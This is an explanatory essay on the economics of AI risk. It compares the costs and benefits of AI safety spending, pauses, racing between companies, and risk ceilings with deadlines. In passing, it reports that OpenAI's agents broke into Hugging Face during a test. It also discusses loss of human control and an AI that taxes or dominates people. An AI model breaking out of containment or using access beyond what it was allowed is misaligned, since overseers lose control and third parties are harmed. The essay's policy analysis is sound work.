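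None of this counts against actual safety research, because the baseline effectiveness was a guess. Under that guess, each of the first few billion dollars lowers the risk by about one in 8 million. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, spending $1 billion breaks even when it lowers the risk by one in 3.4 million. A small programme that chose its projects well could plausibly be more than twice as effective per dollar as the first spending in a programme that consumes a year's GDP.

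### A list of measures with a price

Shulman and Thornley start from particular measures instead of a curve. They list steps the US government could take over a decade to address nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and estimate that these would cost just under $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, including about $122 billion for a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, for research on how to make powerful systems do what their developers intend, how the models work internally, and what rules and institutions should govern them.

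They take their risk estimates for the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. They consider a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people out of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in it.

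They assume that the full list of measures would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit everything known about the present one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. They consider this a modest claim. The estimate is still a judgment, but it is more concrete than Jones's because a reader can question each measure separately, such as the wastewater network or the treaty inspections.

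Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost immediately and gets the full benefit ten years later, and they discount that benefit at 7 percent. They also give a version of the calculation with inputs they find more reasonable.

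| | Cautious version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7 percent | 3 percent |
| Present value of the benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |

The assumed cut in risk accounts for a factor of five, which is most of the gap between the two versions. The cautious version breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so it has little room for error. Its benefits would still exceed the cost if only Americans alive now were counted, since they would receive about 80 percent of the life-years saved, a benefit worth $517 billion.

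AI receives only about 3 percent of the money, so little can be concluded about it from the total. On the cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on AI safety would have to cut the risk over the decade by one in 65,000 to justify the cost. If the risk is 20 percent by 2100, as the concerned forecasters think, the research would need to remove about 0.06 percent of the risk that falls within the decade. If the sceptics are right, it would need to remove about a tenth, which would be hard for any research programme to achieve.

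Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their cost-benefit analysis, partly because counting them would demand sacrifices and partly because many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. A government that accepted the premise might raise taxes on consumption, cut Social Security and medical care, pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky fields, and build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would remove that government from office, but they may agree to pay for some measures that mostly help later generations, such as refuges. Shulman and Thornley think the government should fund those measures once people are willing.

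### The last dollar

A legislator who sees only a package's good average return would approve all of it, even if part of it costs more than it is worth. Suppose the first $200 billion of the $400 billion package achieves 90% of the reduction in risk. On the cautious inputs, that spending produces benefits worth $581 billion. The remaining $200 billion produces benefits worth only $65 billion, a net loss of $135 billion, although the whole package returns $1.60 for each dollar spent.

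Jones's equation avoids this weakness by comparing the last dollar of research with the last dollar of consumption. Shulman and Thornley's calculation has the weakness, but the policy they recommend partly addresses the objection. They want governments to judge each measure on its own return and fund all those that pass a cost-benefit test, and they expect the best measures on their list to do better than the average. They also test the pandemic measures separately. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. COVID-19 cost $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost.

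The $10 billion for AI has no such separate test, and past disasters cannot provide one. A funder can still look for diminishing returns as it awards grants. If the hundredth grant goes to a project that reviewers ranked far below the first ten, the budget has probably grown too fast. These rankings can show when a programme is running out of good projects, though they do not measure risk.

### Break-even studies at RAND

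Break-even analysis can be done without the missing effectiveness figure. In October 2025, Jackson and his colleague David Frelinger published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which covers disasters ranging from industrial accidents to extinction. According to a summary on RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page, they explore what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. In March 2026, RAND published a break-even study of a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy.

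Jackson and Frelinger considered plausible AI incidents that would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, as well as world-ending catastrophes. They modeled these incidents on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson notes that even the largest would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but that enough of them could add up to a very large sum.

A research programme that also prevents smaller incidents needs a smaller cut in catastrophe risk to break even, just as the $500 million rule did when it also prevented fraud. If a programme costs $1 billion a year and prevents $600 million a year in damage from ordinary accidents, the break-even cut falls from one in 3.4 million to one in 8.5 million. Research on reliability is more likely to prevent such accidents than research on how to control systems that do not exist yet, so the two kinds of work need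 separate estimates. The work on future systems may still be the better investment, but only people who believe the catastrophe could happen will think so.

### Whether some spending always passes

The case for at least some spending is robust only if the risk and the share of it that research removes both have lower bounds above zero, and those bounds are high enough together. If the defensible range for either includes zero, the lowest net benefit is a loss of the whole budget, even when the potential loss from the risk is $3.4 quadrillion or more. A $10 billion programme over ten years covers its cost if it removes at least 1.8 percent of the risk, using the sceptics' estimate of 0.016 percent, or about 0.01 percent of the risk, using the concerned forecasters' estimate.

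A lower bound on the risk is easier to defend than one on effectiveness, since few forecasters put the risk at exactly zero and even a strong argument for zero might contain a mistake. Researchers can deliberately hide a fault in a model and measure how often a new method detects it, which is evidence that the method works on that fault. To help prevent a catastrophe, the method must also work on faults that nobody planted and in more capable models, and developers must act on what it finds, but any of these conditions could fail completely.

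The share of the risk removed can also be negative. Jones assumes that more spending always lowers the risk, but some safety research could speed up dangerous capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and a better understanding of how models work could help engineers build stronger ones. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* makes this point about Jones's paper, adding that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it, and would be very concerned if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year.

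That describes a pathway an analyst has to include, even though it is not a study. Suppose a $10 billion programme either lowers the risk of a $3.4 quadrillion loss by one in 100,000, or backfires and raises it. If the programme works, it is worth $34 billion. The table shows how likely it can be to backfire before the expected benefit drops below the cost.

| Harm if it backfires, compared with the gain if it works | Highest tolerable chance of backfiring |
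|---|---|
| Half as large | 47 percent |
| Equal | 35 percent |
| Five times as large | 12 percent |
| Fifty times as large | 1.4 percent |

If safety research can backfire, the possible loss is no longer limited to the budget, because a legislature that caps spending at $10 billion cannot also cap the harm the results might do. The possible loss is then open-ended, like the possible benefit, and we can no longer safely conclude that some spending is justified.

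Legislators can reduce this danger by choosing projects carefully. They can ask, for example, whether a developer would pay for the result in order to build a more capable or more profitable model. Research that developers would pay for on those grounds is the most likely to speed up development, and it needs public money least because companies will fund it anyway. Tests for dangerous behaviour and methods for catching an agent that exceeds its permissions have some commercial value, but less. A positive lower bound on net benefit is easier to defend for a programme limited to that kind of work than for "AI safety research" in general. Starting gradually would let the funder stop before the programme did much harm.

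### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Some people would object even to a programme that could not backfire, because its chance of helping is so small. For example, spending $1 billion to lower the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million has an expected benefit of 100 lives, but it would almost certainly save nobody.

Road safety also depends on tiny changes in probability. A barrier that lowers each American's risk of death by one in 3.4 million saves about 100 people, and nobody calls it a gamble, because the deaths are separate and the saving appears in the accident statistics. Extinction would kill everyone at once, so a programme that lowers its probability by the same amount saves as many people in expectation but will almost certainly make no difference. A government that cares only about expected deaths should value the two programmes equally, while one that wants to be fairly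 sure its money achieved something should prefer the barrier. Neither attitude is irrational, though a government that always insisted on being fairly sure would never prepare for rare disasters.

The danger itself may not be remote either. Even sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about one in 800, which is far more likely than many accidents that governments regulate. One budget has only a tiny effect on that risk, just as one voter has only a tiny effect on an election that someone will certainly win. The objection is stronger against a claim that the catastrophe is extremely improbable but large enough to justify the spending anyway.

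Counting future people makes such claims easy to produce. Suppose 10 quadrillion people will live if humanity survives, and each of their lives counts for $10 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is then worth $100 billion. If someone doubts that the risk would fall by even that much, an advocate can assume a larger future population and reach the same figure. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept every such trade. In the thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging," a stranger exploits this willingness by promising ever larger rewards.

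A probability threshold would block such trades, but it would be arbitrary and have odd results. If officials ignored every hazard with a probability below one in a million, they would ignore 1,000 separate hazards just under that threshold, even though the chance of at least one occurring is nearly one in 1,000. They could also avoid counting a hazard by dividing it into enough parts.

Requiring a causal pathway works better here, as it did for the side effects of incident reports. A bare claim that research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion includes no pathway, so the research might as easily cause the catastrophe as prevent it. Someone can dispute the steps behind a claimed effect of one in 100,000 if it comes with a mechanism and a reason for its size, such as a type of failure that occurs in tests and a method that catches a known fraction of cases. The test is the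 quality of the evidence rather than the size of the probability, although very small probabilities rarely have good evidence behind them.

Shulman and Thornley's approach also limits the problem, because cost-benefit analysis starts from what people would pay for their own safety and does not normally justify spending much more than that. If only living Americans count, a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk of extinction is worth $3,400, which would not fund a single grant. However, the method is weaker for very small risks. Researchers usually estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid risks of around one in 10,000. Applying that value to a risk hundreds of times smaller assumes that people would pay in exact proportion, or about $3 each to avoid a one-in-3.4-million chance of death.

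The drawback of this protection is that people who are not yet born get no weight. A government that finds this too harsh can give them limited rather than unlimited weight. Jones does this by adding one future generation, which triples the value of survival in his model. With that weight, cutting the risk by one in a trillion is worth about $10,000, and the $1 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by one in 10 million.

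## Slowing or pausing frontier development

A legislature can cap its spending on safety research, but a long pause in frontier development has no agreed upper limit on its benefits or on the resulting losses of income and health.

If advanced AI would raise consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave consumption about 7 percent lower in every later year than without the delay. Americans consume about $56,000 each, so their loss would reach $1.5 trillion a year by the end of the delay and then grow by 10 percent a year. Official discount rates are 7 percent at most, so each year's loss has a larger present value than the one before. The total has no limit unless the analyst assumes that fast growth eventually ends. The assumed end date then determines the estimate, much as the cap on losses did for a fat-tailed catastrophe.

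### Counting only lives

A simpler comparison ignores money and counts deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 percent. If advanced AI would prevent some of those deaths, a year's delay costs the lives it would have saved that year. To break even, the delay has to cut the probability of extinction by:

Break-even cut = share of deaths AI would prevent × 60 million ÷ number of people extinction would cost

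| What AI would do | Who counts | Break-even cut for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | People alive now | 0.73 percentage points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | People alive now | 0.073 points |
| End all deaths | People alive now and one future generation of the same size | 0.37 points |
| End all deaths | 10 quadrillion future people | One in 170 million |

The sceptical forecasters, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, should reject a year's delay if AI would end all deaths, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. The concerned forecasters, who put the chance at 20 percent, should accept the delay if it removes at least about 3.7 percent of the risk they estimate. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the sceptics should accept the delay if it removes at least about 60 percent of the risk they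 estimate, and the concerned group should accept it even if it removes only half a percent.

The last row of the table makes waiting look better than it is. If humanity's whole future is at stake, other existential dangers matter too, and a safe AI might remove some of them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk from AI against this background risk. Toby Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 3 percent a century. If AI would end that danger, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by at least 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people are included in the calculation.

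The example leaves out income, illness and pain, and it gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at five. It also assumes that a pause would stop all medical progress from AI, although governments could pause the most capable general models and still allow specialised ones for biology. It excludes disasters short of human extinction and any new danger the pause might create.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

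In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He assumes that running an advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and that humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). He sets the growth rate g at 10 percent and tries yearly extinction risks δ of 1 and 2 percent, which he describes as "completely made up".

One more year of AI raises consumption by g but brings a probability δ of losing everything. If using the AI is worthwhile at all, people should stop when the two are in balance:

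Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ

Jones values a year of life at $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is about 6 in the United States today. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the right side is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5, and they should never start running it. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.7 percent a year, which no forecaster can distinguish from 1 or 2 percent.

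How long they should run the AI depends on γ, which plays the same role as Weitzman's η. With today's consumption set to 1, Jones's utility functions are:

u(c) = 6 + ln c, for γ = 1 (log utility)

u(c) = 7 − 1/c, for γ = 2

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

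These results are for a yearly risk of 1 percent. Under log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. When γ is 2, a 57 percent rise is enough. Utility is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

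| γ | AI raises growth to 10 percent | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10 percent and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

Raising utency from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent, if utility would otherwise stay at 6. But after Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

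Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and someone who gains that much can rationally accept a much larger chance of dying at the start. A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, strengthens the effect. With that lower rate, infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 3.1 percent if AI does not improve health and 91 percent if it halves the death rate.

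These figures compare using AI with never using it, so they don't settle whether to wait. People who would accept a 29 percent risk should still delay for a year if that would lower the risk to 20 percent, and Jones says that waiting may be best while safety work is still reducing the risk. He treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would disagree and set a lower limit on acceptable risk.

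Growiec and Prettner use a similar model but get a limit about 4,000 times lower. With γ at 2, a 3 percent discount rate and growth of 30 percent a year, their planner should develop AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below about one in 100,000. Under log utility, the limit rises to 45 percent.

Most of the difference from Jones's result appears to come from the units of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their published results match a present consumption of about 47,000 times that level, as if a person could live on a dollar a year. With γ at 2, people that far above subsistence already have 99.998 percent of the maximum utility, so AI can add almost nothing. The same assumption makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If present consumption is only seven times subsistence, which matches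 Jones's value of life, their equations give a limit of 7.8 percent. A regulator should therefore not adopt one in 100,000 as a safety standard based on this model.

Their log utility results are no better as a guide. With the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept certain extinction 42 years after AI takes over in return for rapid growth until then, which few voters would agree to. Growiec and Prettner consider γ = 2 realistic for most people but note that the leaders of AI companies, who may take the gamble on everyone's behalf, are probably less cautious.

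### When to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives much more weight to longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

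Like Jones's limits, these compare launching with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time, and finds the delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives:

Best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets m₀ at one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. That implies about 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. People have 40 years left on average, but most of them are young and will die much later, so the current death rate of 0.73 percent better measures the lives lost during a short delay. Using it makes the best delay considerably longer.

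| Risk of launching now | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at the current death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 percent | None | None |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

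The delays of 12 and 20 years are somewhat too long, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, the correction weakens Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually modest. His other qualitative result still holds, that the best delays are longest when research reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. Waiting has little value if research barely reduces the risk, and a long wait is unnecessary if research reduces it quickly. Nobody has measured the actual rate, which is as uncertain as the effectiveness of safety research in Jones's spending model.

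Bostrom also varies his assumptions about what people value. A 3 percent discount rate usually lengthens the best delay, because the centuries that people might gain count for less. Valuing each extra decade less than the one before has the same effect. A better quality of life after launch shortens the best delay. People who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so a government that gives priority to the worst off has a reason to launch sooner.

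His most practical suggestion is to move fast until a dangerous system exists, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Until developers build the system, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects safety to improve quickly for months or perhaps a year and then more slowly. This advice depends on keeping the system contained during testing, which a government could not take for granted, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

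A pause can also backfire, and Bostrom describes many ways it might. Work may move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. A temporary ban may become permanent. He considers a pause by a leading company relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, but the leaders are now at most a few months apart, so such a pause would be short.

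In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI development, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for speed, despite its disclaimers. The reply was that the paper's outlook, which counts only people who are already alive, may be one part of a sound ethical view but not the whole of it. Counting only living people matters here because Bostrom cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay reduces existential risk.

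### When slower is not safer

Stopping AI development would leave other dangers in place. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of danger from technology. A state risk, such as the risk of war with existing nuclear weapons, continues as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established (Goff, 2025).

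Faster progress reduces total state risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer, and richer people give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall of danger an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Acceleration leaves total transition risk unchanged if it only brings the same experiments forward, but it can raise that risk if hurried experiments are more dangerous.

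Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year until a new defence arrives, 50 years from now at the present speed of development. Developing the defence requires experiments that carry an 18 percent risk in total. The table shows the overall risk at different speeds of development. In the last column, the yearly risk from experiments rises with the square of the speed.

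| Speed of progress | Total risk if speed does not affect the experiments | Total risk if hurrying makes them more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present speed | 33 percent | 22 percent |
| Half | 26 percent | 18 percent |
| Present speed | 22 percent | 22 percent |
| Double | 20 percent | 35 percent |

In the middle column, faster is always safer. In the last column, half the present speed is safest, and slowing down further adds more risk from old weapons than it removes from new experiments. Likewise, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be limited but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. According to the abstract of a later version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), this rate "may easily be high".

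The result applies less directly to a pause in frontier AI, because the 2024 paper is about accelerating all technology together. A government could slow the development of the most capable AI models while speeding up work on vaccines and other defences. The argument against a pause is strong only if those defences depend on frontier AI and the existing dangers are large compared with the danger from AI. Growiec and Prettner think misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude more dangerous than the background risks it might remove, which would make state risk a minor reason to hurry.

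### Learning while adoption is slow

People may also need to use a technology to find out how dangerous it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that spreads through many sectors of the economy while society learns about its risks. The best policy in their model is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

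Suppose a hypothetical AI system would be worth $1 trillion a year if everyone used it. It has a 20 percent chance of causing lasting damage, which would cost $10 trillion at full use and proportionately less at smaller scales. A year of use at any scale reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is safe, its later benefits are worth another $5 trillion. If it is harmful, the government withdraws it.

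Full adoption has an expected value of $3 trillion: $1 trillion in the first year, minus $2 trillion of expected damage, plus $4 trillion of expected later benefits. Starting with a tenth of users lowers the first-year benefit to $0.1 trillion and the expected damage to $0.2 trillion, which raises the expected value to $3.9 trillion. A one-year pause is worth slightly more, $4 trillion, if laboratory tests can reveal as much as real use. If they reveal nothing, the government faces the same choice a year later.

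In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, the economist Joshua Gans also concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during it, and that without learning only people who are very worried should support one. A pause with no stated end or test for ending it might also discourage investment by making future rules uncertain. Gans (2024) cites a similar effect found by Galasso and Luo, in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible.

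Gradual adoption works best when early damage is limited and people can withdraw the product. It offers little protection if a single system could cause extinction, because adoption by even a tenth of users might expose everyone to the full risk.

### Companies in a race

How much a slowdown reduces the risk also depends on who takes part. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their model, when more companies enter the race, each one puts a larger share into speed, and the probability of a disaster rises. A company may keep racing even when it expects to end up worse off by doing so.

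Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth $300 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $2 trillion. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both race and 8 percent if only one does. If both race, each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so each expects to gain $135 billion and lose $200 billion, a net loss of $65 billion. A company that drops out while its rival continues has an expected loss of $160 billion. Neither company gains by stopping alone, although both would be better off if both stopped.

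One company's pause therefore cuts the risk by 2 percentage points in this example, while a joint pause cuts it by 10. A company that can credibly commit to going slower may cut the risk by more than 2 points, because in the model its rivals slow down too. Limits on computing power are less reliable, because when there are only a few competitors, extra resources can improve safety by letting each company work on both safety and speed.

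Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can choose any speed from a full pause to the maximum. Developing beyond a safety threshold, which rises over time, creates a risk of disaster for both. In one outcome of the model, equally advanced companies pause when they are slightly past the threshold but race when they are far past it, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. Racing can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the same model and adds that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A government that wants a joint pause therefore needs a way to check what each company has built, and its estimate of the pause's benefit should depend on how well those checks work.

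### Inputs that can reverse the answer

A small change in one assumption can turn a good delay into a bad one. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, a one-year delay removes a tenth of that risk, and AI would prevent a quarter of all deaths. The delay saves 41 million lives on average by reducing the risk and loses 15 million by postponing medical progress, a net gain of 26 million. Each row below changes only the assumptions it lists.

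| Changed assumption | Average net effect on lives |
|---|---|
| None | +26 million |
| The chance of extinction is 1 percent | −7 million |
| The delay removes 3 percent of the risk | −3 million |
| AI would end all deaths | −19 million |
| The disaster would kill a quarter of humanity | −5 million |
| Faster progress after the delay adds back 0.4 percentage points of risk | −7 million |
| AI would end all deaths, and one future generation counts | +22 million |

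Economists have only begun to study the possibility that a disaster would leave many people alive. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI with no concern for people might still prefer to trade with them or tax them. The worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival one, and that the AI cares little about the future. The argument is theoretical, and people could still end up permanently poor or powerless, but it shows that loss of control and extinction need separate probabilities.

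If the analysis also counts income gains, the acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. In Jones's results, raising γ from 1 to 2 can reduce the acceptable risk from a third to a twentieth. More data would narrow some of these ranges, especially the one for how much AI speeds up medicine, but it would not determine how much weight to give future people.

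### The 2026 debate on pacing

According to The National, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent safety evaluators, common standards among companies and international cooperation in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also proposed giving governments more authority over particularly dangerous deployments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who lead competing companies, backed calls for more oversight.

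The National explains their support with the economist Arthur Pigou's idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. It adds that common rules keep any one company from having to hold back alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that companies can gain from shared limits. Such support is consistent with a sincere fear of disaster, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The National's article describes the overall cost of AI to society as hard to calculate, and doesn't estimate how much risk a slower pace would remove or how much income and health would be lost.

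Debates about "pacing" cover both independent evaluators and agreements to develop more slowly. The two need separate estimates because evaluators are mainly a form of audit, while an agreement to slow down is closer to a pause.

Some opponents of slowing down do cite models. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to suggest that faster may be safer. 2PM turns the paper into advice for executives and calls the reflex to slow down "structurally misguided", although according to the passage it quotes, faster growth increases transition risk if hurried experiments are disproportionately dangerous. The US administration's order against state AI laws did not weigh a rule's burden against the harm it might prevent, because its "minimally burdensome" standard covers only the burden.

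Advocates have been more willing to estimate the total risk than how much a slowdown would reduce it. If a one-year slowdown removed a tenth of the 70 percent risk in Marcus Williams's forecast, the risk would fall by 7 percentage points, almost ten times the reduction that the lives-only example requires even if AI would end all deaths. But his forecast did not include an estimate of the risk that would remain after a slowdown.

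## What can be concluded without a reliable total

Calculating the net benefit of a slowdown requires an estimate of how much risk would remain afterwards. Without one, economists can still work out what a slowdown would need to succeed, which designs do better, and how badly a given rule could turn out.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on "pacing" AI. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a group of AI forecasters defines pacing as moderating when developers in a country build AI above a given level of capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the group's four options:

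- a temporary pause, during which all computing power serves customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent
- a delay of, say, nine months before developers may use a new model for AI research
- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, which outside assessors would enforce

Gan combines the cap with a deadline. A regulator could easily promise low risk if development had no time limit, or fast development if risk did not matter, but it is difficult to promise both.

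Gan's model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. The AI Futures Project thinks that at full speed this transition would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan treats as an irreversible loss of human control. The group also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows 12 months of delay, or 30 months in total.

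Safety research lowers the hazard rate as follows:

Hazard rate = hazard rate without safety research × e^(−S)

The hazard rate halves each time S, the stock of safety knowledge, grows by 0.69. Without safety research, the last model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe about 94 percent likely within a month. That rate is about 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

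How long that takes depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan fits this number to another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. At the fitted value, a month of research using the normal 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all the computing power makes research only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and S grows by 0.236 a month:

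Shortest time = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months

At the fitted productivity, the research would take 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months allowed. At half that productivity, it would take 34.4 months and miss the deadline. To finish on time, productivity must be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that, no policy can fulfill both promises, regardless of the order of the work.

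Reaching 0.57 does not guarantee success. In the calculation, safety research gets all the computing power for the whole 30 months, which leaves none for developing the models.

### A policy that keeps both promises

Gan also constructs a policy that does work if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. For the first year, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer puts the rest into safety research.

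At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, but the five-year loss looks small because growing computing power and better models make the later years far more valuable.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Whether it can promise both | Five-year services lost |
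|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | Not applicable |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13 percent |
| 1 (the fitted value) | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1 percent |

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research therefore has measurable value in the model. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value, instead of below 0.69, would cut the cost to customers by more than two-thirds.

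Gan calls his numbers judgments, not estimates, and he does not convert risk into service value, so he does not claim that the policy is worth the loss of services. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the policy would give up 13 percent of services to cut risk by 67 percentage points. The same sacrifice would cut risk by about 0.11 percentage points if the risk at full speed were 0.12 percent, the sceptical forecasters' figure.

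The policy would also be difficult to put into practice. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the rule. The policy depends on that growth, but a company with no customers for 30 months would have trouble paying for it. Enforcement would also require outside assessors to measure the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

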